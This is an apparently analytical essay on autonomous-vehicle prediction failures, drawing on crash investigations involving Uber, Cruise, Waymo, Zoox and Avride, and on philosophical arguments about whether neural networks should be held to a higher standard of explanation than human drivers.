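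### A pedestrian without a goal

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (20 m/s) when it first detected her. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* is the official account. The table gives the classifications and predicted paths that the NTSB recovered from the car's records.

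| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the left lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
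| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's system predicted each road user's path from its typical goal and recorded positions. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the usual goal was to follow that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object classed as "other" and treated it as standing still. Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road. Classifying her as a pedestrian might not have been enough to predict that she would cross, because the system assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from their movement only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

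An earlier correct prediction could have prevented the crash. Uber capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s can stop in about 42 m, and this one was about 50 m from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash. When the system predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The safety driver was looking down at the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

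Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it and to treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also ended the one-second suppression. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that this version included other changes too. Because the changes were not tested separately, the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from keeping the earlier positions.

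The investigation was able to answer the network question (what in the scene and the calculation produced the output) for the predicted path because the design contained explicit rules about goals and discarded positions. It did not explain why the classification kept changing, and the classifier is the part most likely to have been a learned network. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the missing crosswalk. Elsewhere, it writes that the system could identify pedestrians but would not expect them to cross there. If the second account is right, the missing crosswalk explains why the system assigned her no goal, but not why it misclassified her.

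### A bus with a hidden front section

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report. An articulated bus has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes what happened:

1. The bus pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, which detected both sections.
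2. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one.
3. The bus slowed down, but the system continued to estimate that the hidden front section was moving forward.
4. It predicted that the rear section would follow the front one, so the car braked too late.

Uber's system had discarded old positions too readily, while Cruise's relied too long on an estimate it could no longer check. The Cruise case is the closest of the early cases to a cut-in, because the bus had just pulled into the car's lane, but the system's mistake was about what the bus would do next.

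Cruise partly answers the network question by identifying the wrong estimate and how it led to late braking. It traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and replaced the software in all 300 affected systems two days after the crash. But in its report, Cruise doesn't disclose whether the estimate came from a written rule or a learned model, what the January release had changed, or how it confirmed the cause. One check would be to run the previous release on the recorded scene. If that version braked in time, the January change would be the likely cause.

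If the faulty part was learned, engineers would need to know why training had produced it and why tests had missed it. Cruise did not explain this either. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E029* lists the cause as "NR", meaning not reported.

### A pickup towed at an angle

On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along the centre turn lane. The tow truck was driving straight, but the pickup stayed at an angle behind it and partly occupied the next lane. A Waymo car approaching in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck did not stop, and another Waymo car then did the same. Nobody was injured.

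Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the system's incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Neither document gives the predicted path, and the recall report has "NR" for the cause. Waymo developed and tested a fix, began installing it nine days after the collisions and had updated all 444 vehicles by 12 January 2024. The company gives no details of how it found the fault.

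Waymo's explanation links a feature of the scene to the error, but several different faults in the predictor would fit it:

- **Heading:** The system may have expected vehicles to move in the direction they were pointing. It should then also fail when a car slides sideways on ice.
- **An independent driver:** It may have treated the pickup as a car that someone was driving and that would soon straighten up or leave the lane. It should then also fail with other towed vehicles.
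- **Too few examples:** The training data may have contained almost no vehicles towed this way, so nothing had taught the network what to predict for one.

An engineer could test the first two by straightening the pickup in the recording, or by keeping its angle and removing the tow truck. The second collision makes a momentary sensor fault unlikely, since two cars made the same error. It also shows how a mistake in shared software can recur before anyone has time to correct it.

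### A car that stopped before the lane

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi hit a passenger car in Las Vegas after it predicted a cut-in that did not happen. The other car stopped instead of entering the robotaxi's lane. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Software Recall After Self-Driving Crash* (2025), the robotaxi slowed and steered right, while the other car stayed in the shoulder lane. The robotaxi then braked hard but could not avoid the car. Tesla's cut-in detector had raised similar false alarms.

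Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the error as an "inaccurately confident prediction" about a vehicle creeping out of a driveway. A single crash can't establish that the confidence was too high. If a model gives a well-calibrated probability of 0.95 that such drivers will keep going, about five in every 100 will still stop, and the planner should allow for them. To show overconfidence, Zoox would need to compare predictions with outcomes across many such scenes, but its report doesn't include that comparison.

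According to the recall report, Zoox used simulation and analysis to confirm, two days after the crash, that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. This has at least two possible explanations. The predictor may become overconfident only at higher speeds, or it may make the same mistake at any speed but leave the car enough room to recover at lower speeds. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 29 m to stop from 45 mph but only 13 m from 30 mph. If the second explanation is right, keeping the cars on slower roads, as Zoox did for several days, would make the mistake less dangerous without fixing the predictor.

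Zoox wrote that it had confirmed the "root cause" by 11 April, and it updated its 270 vehicles by 17 April. But the form's entry for the cause only repeats that the Zoox vehicle may make an inaccurately confident prediction and be unable to avoid a collision. Zoox's engineers may know more, but the public account doesn't show whether the other car's slow approach, its angle or its position in the driveway produced the prediction.

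### Missing inputs and lane-change crashes

Other recent cases involve the predictor's input rather than its prediction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns the risk that a robotaxi loses track of a person right beside it. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that the car slowed from 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact. A predictor can't forecast a particular child's path before the car detects the child, so a better question is whether the system should have allowed for someone behind the SUV.

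The recent investigation most relevant to lane changes is into Avride, whose robotaxis operate on Uber's service in Texas. NHTSA opened it in May 2026 after 16 crashes, all with a safety monitor on board. *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports that one car merged into a van while avoiding a truck. In many of the crashes, Avride's planner chose a bad manoeuvre, so they were not necessarily failures to predict other drivers. But *Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds* reports that Avride's cars also failed to slow or yield for vehicles entering their lane.

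NHTSA assessed the behaviour from crash videos and wrote that it might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Investigators can't tell from video alone which part of the system was at fault. When another car cuts in, the system may fail to detect it or may wrongly predict that it will stay in its lane. Or it may predict the cut-in correctly but choose a path that leaves too little room. "Assertiveness" suggests a planning fault, but investigators would need the recorded detections and predictions to confirm this. Avride said that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had triggered many of the events.

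Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, the defect is that the older software may change lanes, merge or veer without yielding or keeping a safe distance. This summary describes the cars' behaviour but doesn't explain its cause.

### Whether the fixes worked

A company can correct a failure without explaining it. Engineers could add scenes with angled tow trucks to the training data, retrain the network and check that it now predicts them correctly. This may prevent another crash of exactly the same kind, but engineers would learn little about related scenes. Uber's explanation was more useful. Once engineers knew that reclassification erased an object's earlier positions, they could expect trouble with any object that was hard to classify, including a cyclist or a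 person pushing a pram.

Distance driven without another crash is weak evidence that a fix works when the scene is rare. Waymo had driven just over 10 million miles without a human driver by February 2024. Suppose its cars meet a vehicle towed at such an angle once every 10 million miles on average. Even with no fix, they would have a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of driving the next 10 million miles without meeting one. It would take about 30 million miles to reduce that chance to 5%. Simulations that vary the angle, speed and lane position can test the fix much sooner, if they are realistic.

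Uber's later driving provided little evidence either, because the company resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash. A separate safety system may have been the more reliable protection. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulated versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but they show how a second system can prevent a crash even if nobody understands the error in the first. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's system switched on.

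When a situation is common, repeated failures soon show that a fix is incomplete. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The case is a useful test of software remedies, although the failure was not one of predicting another vehicle's movement. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that NHTSA began reviewing the remedy in November 2026. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after the date Waymo said the fix was fully installed. This indicates that the fix did not end the problem, but it does not show that the cars became worse, because greater attention may have increased the number of reports.

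### Recording, reporting and explanation duties

UN Regulation No. 157, which contains the model of a careful driver facing a cut-in, also requires a data recorder. The recorder logs the time of events such as the system's activation, a prompt for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. It does not have to log predictions about other vehicles. After a crash in the truck scene, a log of only the required events could show when the ego vehicle began an emergency manoeuvre, but not whether its predictor had given a lane change a probability of 0.80 or 0.10.

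EU Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show how they have identified and controlled risks. This is the purpose of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Manufacturers must also record data and report safety-relevant events once the vehicles are in service. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to vehicle-approval law.

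Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for safety authorisation, data sharing and inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risk rather than assign blame. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so most of these duties do not yet apply in 2026.

American federal rules rely heavily on companies reporting problems after they occur. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes. Cruise reported its bus collision the next day, and Zoox reported the Las Vegas crash after five days. Companies must also file a report when they recall software for a safety defect. The form has an entry for the cause, but in the Cruise and Waymo forms that NHTSA published, the entry reads "NR". After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require companies testing automated cars to submit safety self-assessments,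 which were voluntary at the time. Such an assessment would describe how a company manages risk but would not explain why its network made a particular prediction.

None of these rules specifically requires a company to explain an individual prediction. Investigators can ask for more than the rules require, as the NTSB did when it requested a playback of the Tempe data. What they can establish depends on what the company has kept. With the recorded inputs and the exact software version, they can rerun the prediction, then remove a vehicle or change its speed and see whether the output changes.

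## Must a network explain itself better than a human driver can?

An experienced driver eases off the accelerator just before a car in the next lane pulls out. Asked how she could tell, she says she "just knew", or perhaps that the car was catching up with a truck. People accept such answers from one another, although the first gives no reason and the second may give the wrong one. It is not obvious why a network that outputs 0.80 for a lane change should need a better explanation.

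The philosopher Michael Polanyi said that "we can know more than we can tell", meaning that people can do skilled things and make fine distinctions without being able to say how. Judging traffic is probably an example, since a driver might react to a car's first few centimetres of sideways movement without being able to name that cue. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) add in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people also sometimes give explanations that go beyond what they can know.

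### How well people know their own reasons

In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, women read a long file about an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, had been in a serious car accident, and was someone the participant would later meet. Participants rated how much they liked her and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible they thought she was. They then said how much each fact had influenced each rating.

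Participants saw different versions of the file, so the researchers could calculate how much each fact had really changed the ratings. They also asked observers who had never seen the file to guess how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and real effects |
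|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were right about intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated at 0.98 with the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on the same everyday theories about what influences such judgements. Participants' reports were accurate when the theory was right, and introspection did not make them more accurate.

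Each correlation seems to compare only five values, one for each fact, so a figure near zero is very uncertain. The correlations also use group averages, which can't show whether the people most influenced by a fact were also the ones who reported its influence. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their studies don't show that people could never report accurately.

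Their best-known study has attracted more criticism. In a shop, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, reply that position was probably not the immediate cause. If shoppers looked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last, they would end up with the right-hand pair, and "quality" would be an honest account of their rule. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that critics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Newell and Shanks also cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers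 could, so the claim that self-reports add nothing is too strong.

The driver's remark about the truck could still come from a theory about driving rather than a memory of what influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be fairly accurate where they have been trained in explicit rules, as with a mechanic diagnosing an engine. A driving instructor may well have told her to watch for cars closing on trucks. She would then mention the truck whether or not it had influenced her, much as LC-LLM learned to write reasons from a program's rules about lane changes.

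Nisbett and Wilson propose a stricter standard for awareness, under which a person's report must be more accurate than an outsider's guess. The same standard would suit a model's written explanations. If a stranger who has seen only the traffic can predict the network's behaviour as accurately as the explanation does, the explanation is no evidence of access to how the network reached its output.

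### The case against a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use such findings to argue that people often demand too much of algorithms. Their main examples are decisions about parole, loans and sentencing. A judge's stated reasons do not describe what happened in the judge's brain, and a judge who has already decided which outcome is fair may search for a precedent to support it. Yet a committee of Britain's House of Lords wrote in 2018 that no AI system should be deployed where it could substantially affect someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues object that this requirement could keep accurate systems out of the areas where they would help most.

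Zerilli and colleagues base their alternative on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways of explaining behaviour. The physical stance describes matter and forces, the design stance describes how the parts work together, and the intentional stance describes beliefs and desires. In the truck scene, an intentional explanation would be that the ego vehicle "expects" the other car to overtake. People justify their actions to one another at this level, so Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should usually be explained this way too.

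They still support a right to an explanation, and they recommend stating how much each factor counted or what change would have altered the result. In one of their examples, a customer learns that she would have qualified for the cheapest car insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night. Such explanations, known as attributions and counterfactuals, can be at the right level for their audience without being faithful to how the network reached its result.

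Young (2022) reports that psychologists have suggested people worry more about algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide. That may explain why people demand transparency, but the demand could still be justified even if their reason for it is bad.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that such AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second. One reason to doubt it for driving is that a network and a human driver can be equally opaque yet differ in how they fail, how many people they affect and how easily someone could find out more about them.

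### Design faults and "proper black boxes"

*Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) defends a double standard with the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX whose crash killed 189 people. The software that controlled the aircraft's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. An intentional explanation would be that the system "believed" the nose was too high. This is true but of little use, because the fault was a design that let one bad sensor cause a disaster, and only a design explanation identifies it.

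Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design explanations can matter for people too. When a patient with a neurological disorder involuntarily swears at strangers, the disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed wish to insult them. But nobody can yet trace most human decisions through the brain or rewire a driver's brain, whereas engineers can inspect and change software. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what an algorithm does than for what another person does, which justifies holding algorithms to a higher standard by default.

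Their other argument concerns what they call proper black boxes, networks whose internal features match nothing a person could state as a belief. They imagine an image classifier that depends on a feature such as x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is the colour value of a pixel. On Dennett's account, attributing a belief to a system is justified only if it helps to predict the system's behaviour. If attributing beliefs to the network doesn't help to predict what it does, its behaviour has no intentional explanation.

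Dennett's condition also makes Zerilli and colleagues' standard more demanding than it first appears. "It expects the driver to pass the truck" implies that removing the truck should lower the prediction. The earlier drift network's prediction would stay at 0.80, so the description fails. "It expects drifting cars to keep drifting" would still hold with the truck removed. An intentional explanation therefore has to hold in the same changed scenes that engineers use to test whether an explanation is faithful.

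Günther and Kasirzadeh are less convincing when they say that design explanations remain available for proper black boxes. The aircraft's reliance on one sensor and Uber's rule for discarding old positions were engineering choices that investigators could describe in a sentence. A design explanation of a learned predictor can show that the network had no input for indicator lights, but not which of its inputs the network came to depend on.

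### Driver and network in the truck scene

When the driver mentions the truck, her listener assumes that a slow tractor would probably have had the same effect, and that a truck two lanes away would not. People can assume this because they have driven in similar traffic and recognise the same kinds of reasons. When the same explanation is given for a network, someone has to test these assumptions before relying on them. ALVINN, for example, followed the grass at the roadside, and no human driver would have said that was how to find the road.

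A driver can also answer questions, such as whether she would have slowed if the truck hadn't been there. But her answer may come from the same everyday theories as her first explanation, and nobody can put her back in the moment before she braked to test it. Engineers can rerun a network a thousand times, changing one thing each time. Zerilli and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people, but algorithms clearly do for this kind of question.

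Human failures are easier to anticipate than a network's. Tired drivers react late, drunk ones misjudge gaps, and most people can recognise the signs and keep their distance. Networks can fail in scenes that a person would handle easily, and the car may show no warning signs beforehand.

The other large difference is that cars sharing a network can all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet a pickup being towed at an angle, and each independently has a 1% chance of misjudging it. About ten will do so. If 1,000 cars instead share one network, with a 1% chance that training has left it unable to predict such a vehicle, the expected number of errors is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of a thousand. Waymo's two collisions with the same pickup were a small example of this.

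An explanation is more valuable when the same error is likely to be repeated. Ten drivers may have made their mistakes for ten different reasons, so explaining one does little to prevent the others. In the fleet, a correct explanation of the first error could prevent up to 999 more. Zerilli and colleagues consider a similar objection, that one algorithm can affect millions of people. They reply that some officials and courts do too, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, whether a person or an algorithm decides. By that rule, a fleet's predictor should meet a higher standard than a single driver, because its errors affect more people.

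### Does opacity prevent understanding?

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys holds that some processes are essentially opaque to people, because our limits prevent us from knowing every relevant part of them. If one prediction took a billion multiplications, a person doing one per second without a break would need almost 32 years to check it. But which parts are relevant depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether a truck affected the prediction may need only two runs of the network, one with the truck and one without.

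Kathleen Creel distinguishes between the transparency of an algorithm, of its realisation in code, and of a particular run. An engineer could know the general rule a predictor follows but miss an error in the code that implements it. Even if the rule and the code were both clear, the run might not be, for instance if a sensor dropped several frames just before a crash. In the Tempe case, the NTSB recovered much of the run but could not explain the changing classifications. Human drivers leave no comparable record, so a well-instrumented car is more transparent than they are on this measure.

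Emily Sullivan argues that understanding something through a model often depends less on the model's transparency than on how well evidence links the model to what it represents. Suppose a researcher uses a network to study why people change lanes. If independent studies show that slow vehicles lead drivers to overtake, a network that has learned this pattern can help explain traffic even if its calculation is obscure. The researcher would learn very little about drivers from a fully readable network that relied on a car's position in one set of recordings. However, evidence about why drivers change lanes doesn't explain how the network reaches its predictions.

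Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is what we need. People usually want it for some further purpose, such as finding errors or preventing unfair treatment, and there may be other ways to achieve that. To avoid hitting towed vehicles, for example, engineers can simulate hundreds of them without learning what any activation means. But someone has to think of towed vehicles first. In the CW-Net cyclist test, the car's safe stops hid a fault in the planner, and a low concept score led people to look for one.

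### Trusting the record

Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials have shown that it works, although researchers are still unsure how. A predictor could earn trust in the same way, through its record. People largely judge drivers this way too, such as when a passenger trusts someone because of their thirty years of safe driving rather than their account of how they judge gaps.

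Zerilli and colleagues distinguish accrediting a decision-maker, which means checking that it has the right qualifications, from auditing its performance, which means continuing to check that it does the job properly. They recommend both where the stakes are high. Most drivers pass a test once and then face little systematic monitoring, whereas a company can compare every prediction its cars make with what the other vehicle did next. Regulators could therefore ask for a much fuller record of performance from a fleet than they could get from a person.

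The weakness is that the record is thinnest for rare scenes. Suppose a predictor has handled 100,000 cut-ins without a serious error. If the scenes are independent and typical of future traffic, its true error rate is probably below 3 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. But if only 20 of those scenes involved a towed vehicle, the same calculation for towed vehicles gives

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

An error rate as high as 14% in those scenes would still be compatible with the perfect record.

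Human drivers also have little track record in rare scenes, but someone who has never seen a pickup towed backwards can still work out that it will go where the tow truck goes. We can't tell from a network's record on ordinary cut-ins whether it has learned something that generalises equally well.

The comparison with medicine also fails when a predictor is retrained, because its weights change, whereas a drug keeps the same chemical structure after its trial. Retrained copies of one model differed in which road users helped their forecasts, so a developer can't simply assume that the old version's record applies to the new one. Doctors still want to know how a drug works, partly because this helps them predict which other drugs will cause trouble. Knowing how a predictor works would likewise help engineers decide which rare scenes to test.

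### Facts and purposes

Some of these disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. To find out whether drivers know their own reasons, researchers could show them recorded scenes with and without the truck, and with and without the drift, and measure how their predictions change. The drivers would then say what had influenced them, and outsiders would guess from a written description. If the drivers' reports matched the measured changes better than the guesses did, Nisbett and Wilson would be wrong about this skill. Whether a description in terms of beliefs predicts a network's behaviour is also a factual question, and the answer may differ between networks.

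Other disagreements are about what an explanation is for. Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with justifying a decision to the person it affects, such as a prisoner refused parole. Günther and Kasirzadeh want explanations to help designers find and correct faults. Sullivan asks what people can learn about the world from a model. No experiment can show which of these aims is right, and an explanation that serves one may be useless for another.

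A lane-change prediction doesn't fit the first aim very well, because nobody applies for one and the driver it concerns will normally never learn that it was made. A passenger who asks why the car slowed down can reasonably be told what a taxi driver would say, that the other car looked as if it was about to pull out, provided that this is true of the system. But the company has less excuse than a taxi driver for stopping there, because only the company can test its answer.
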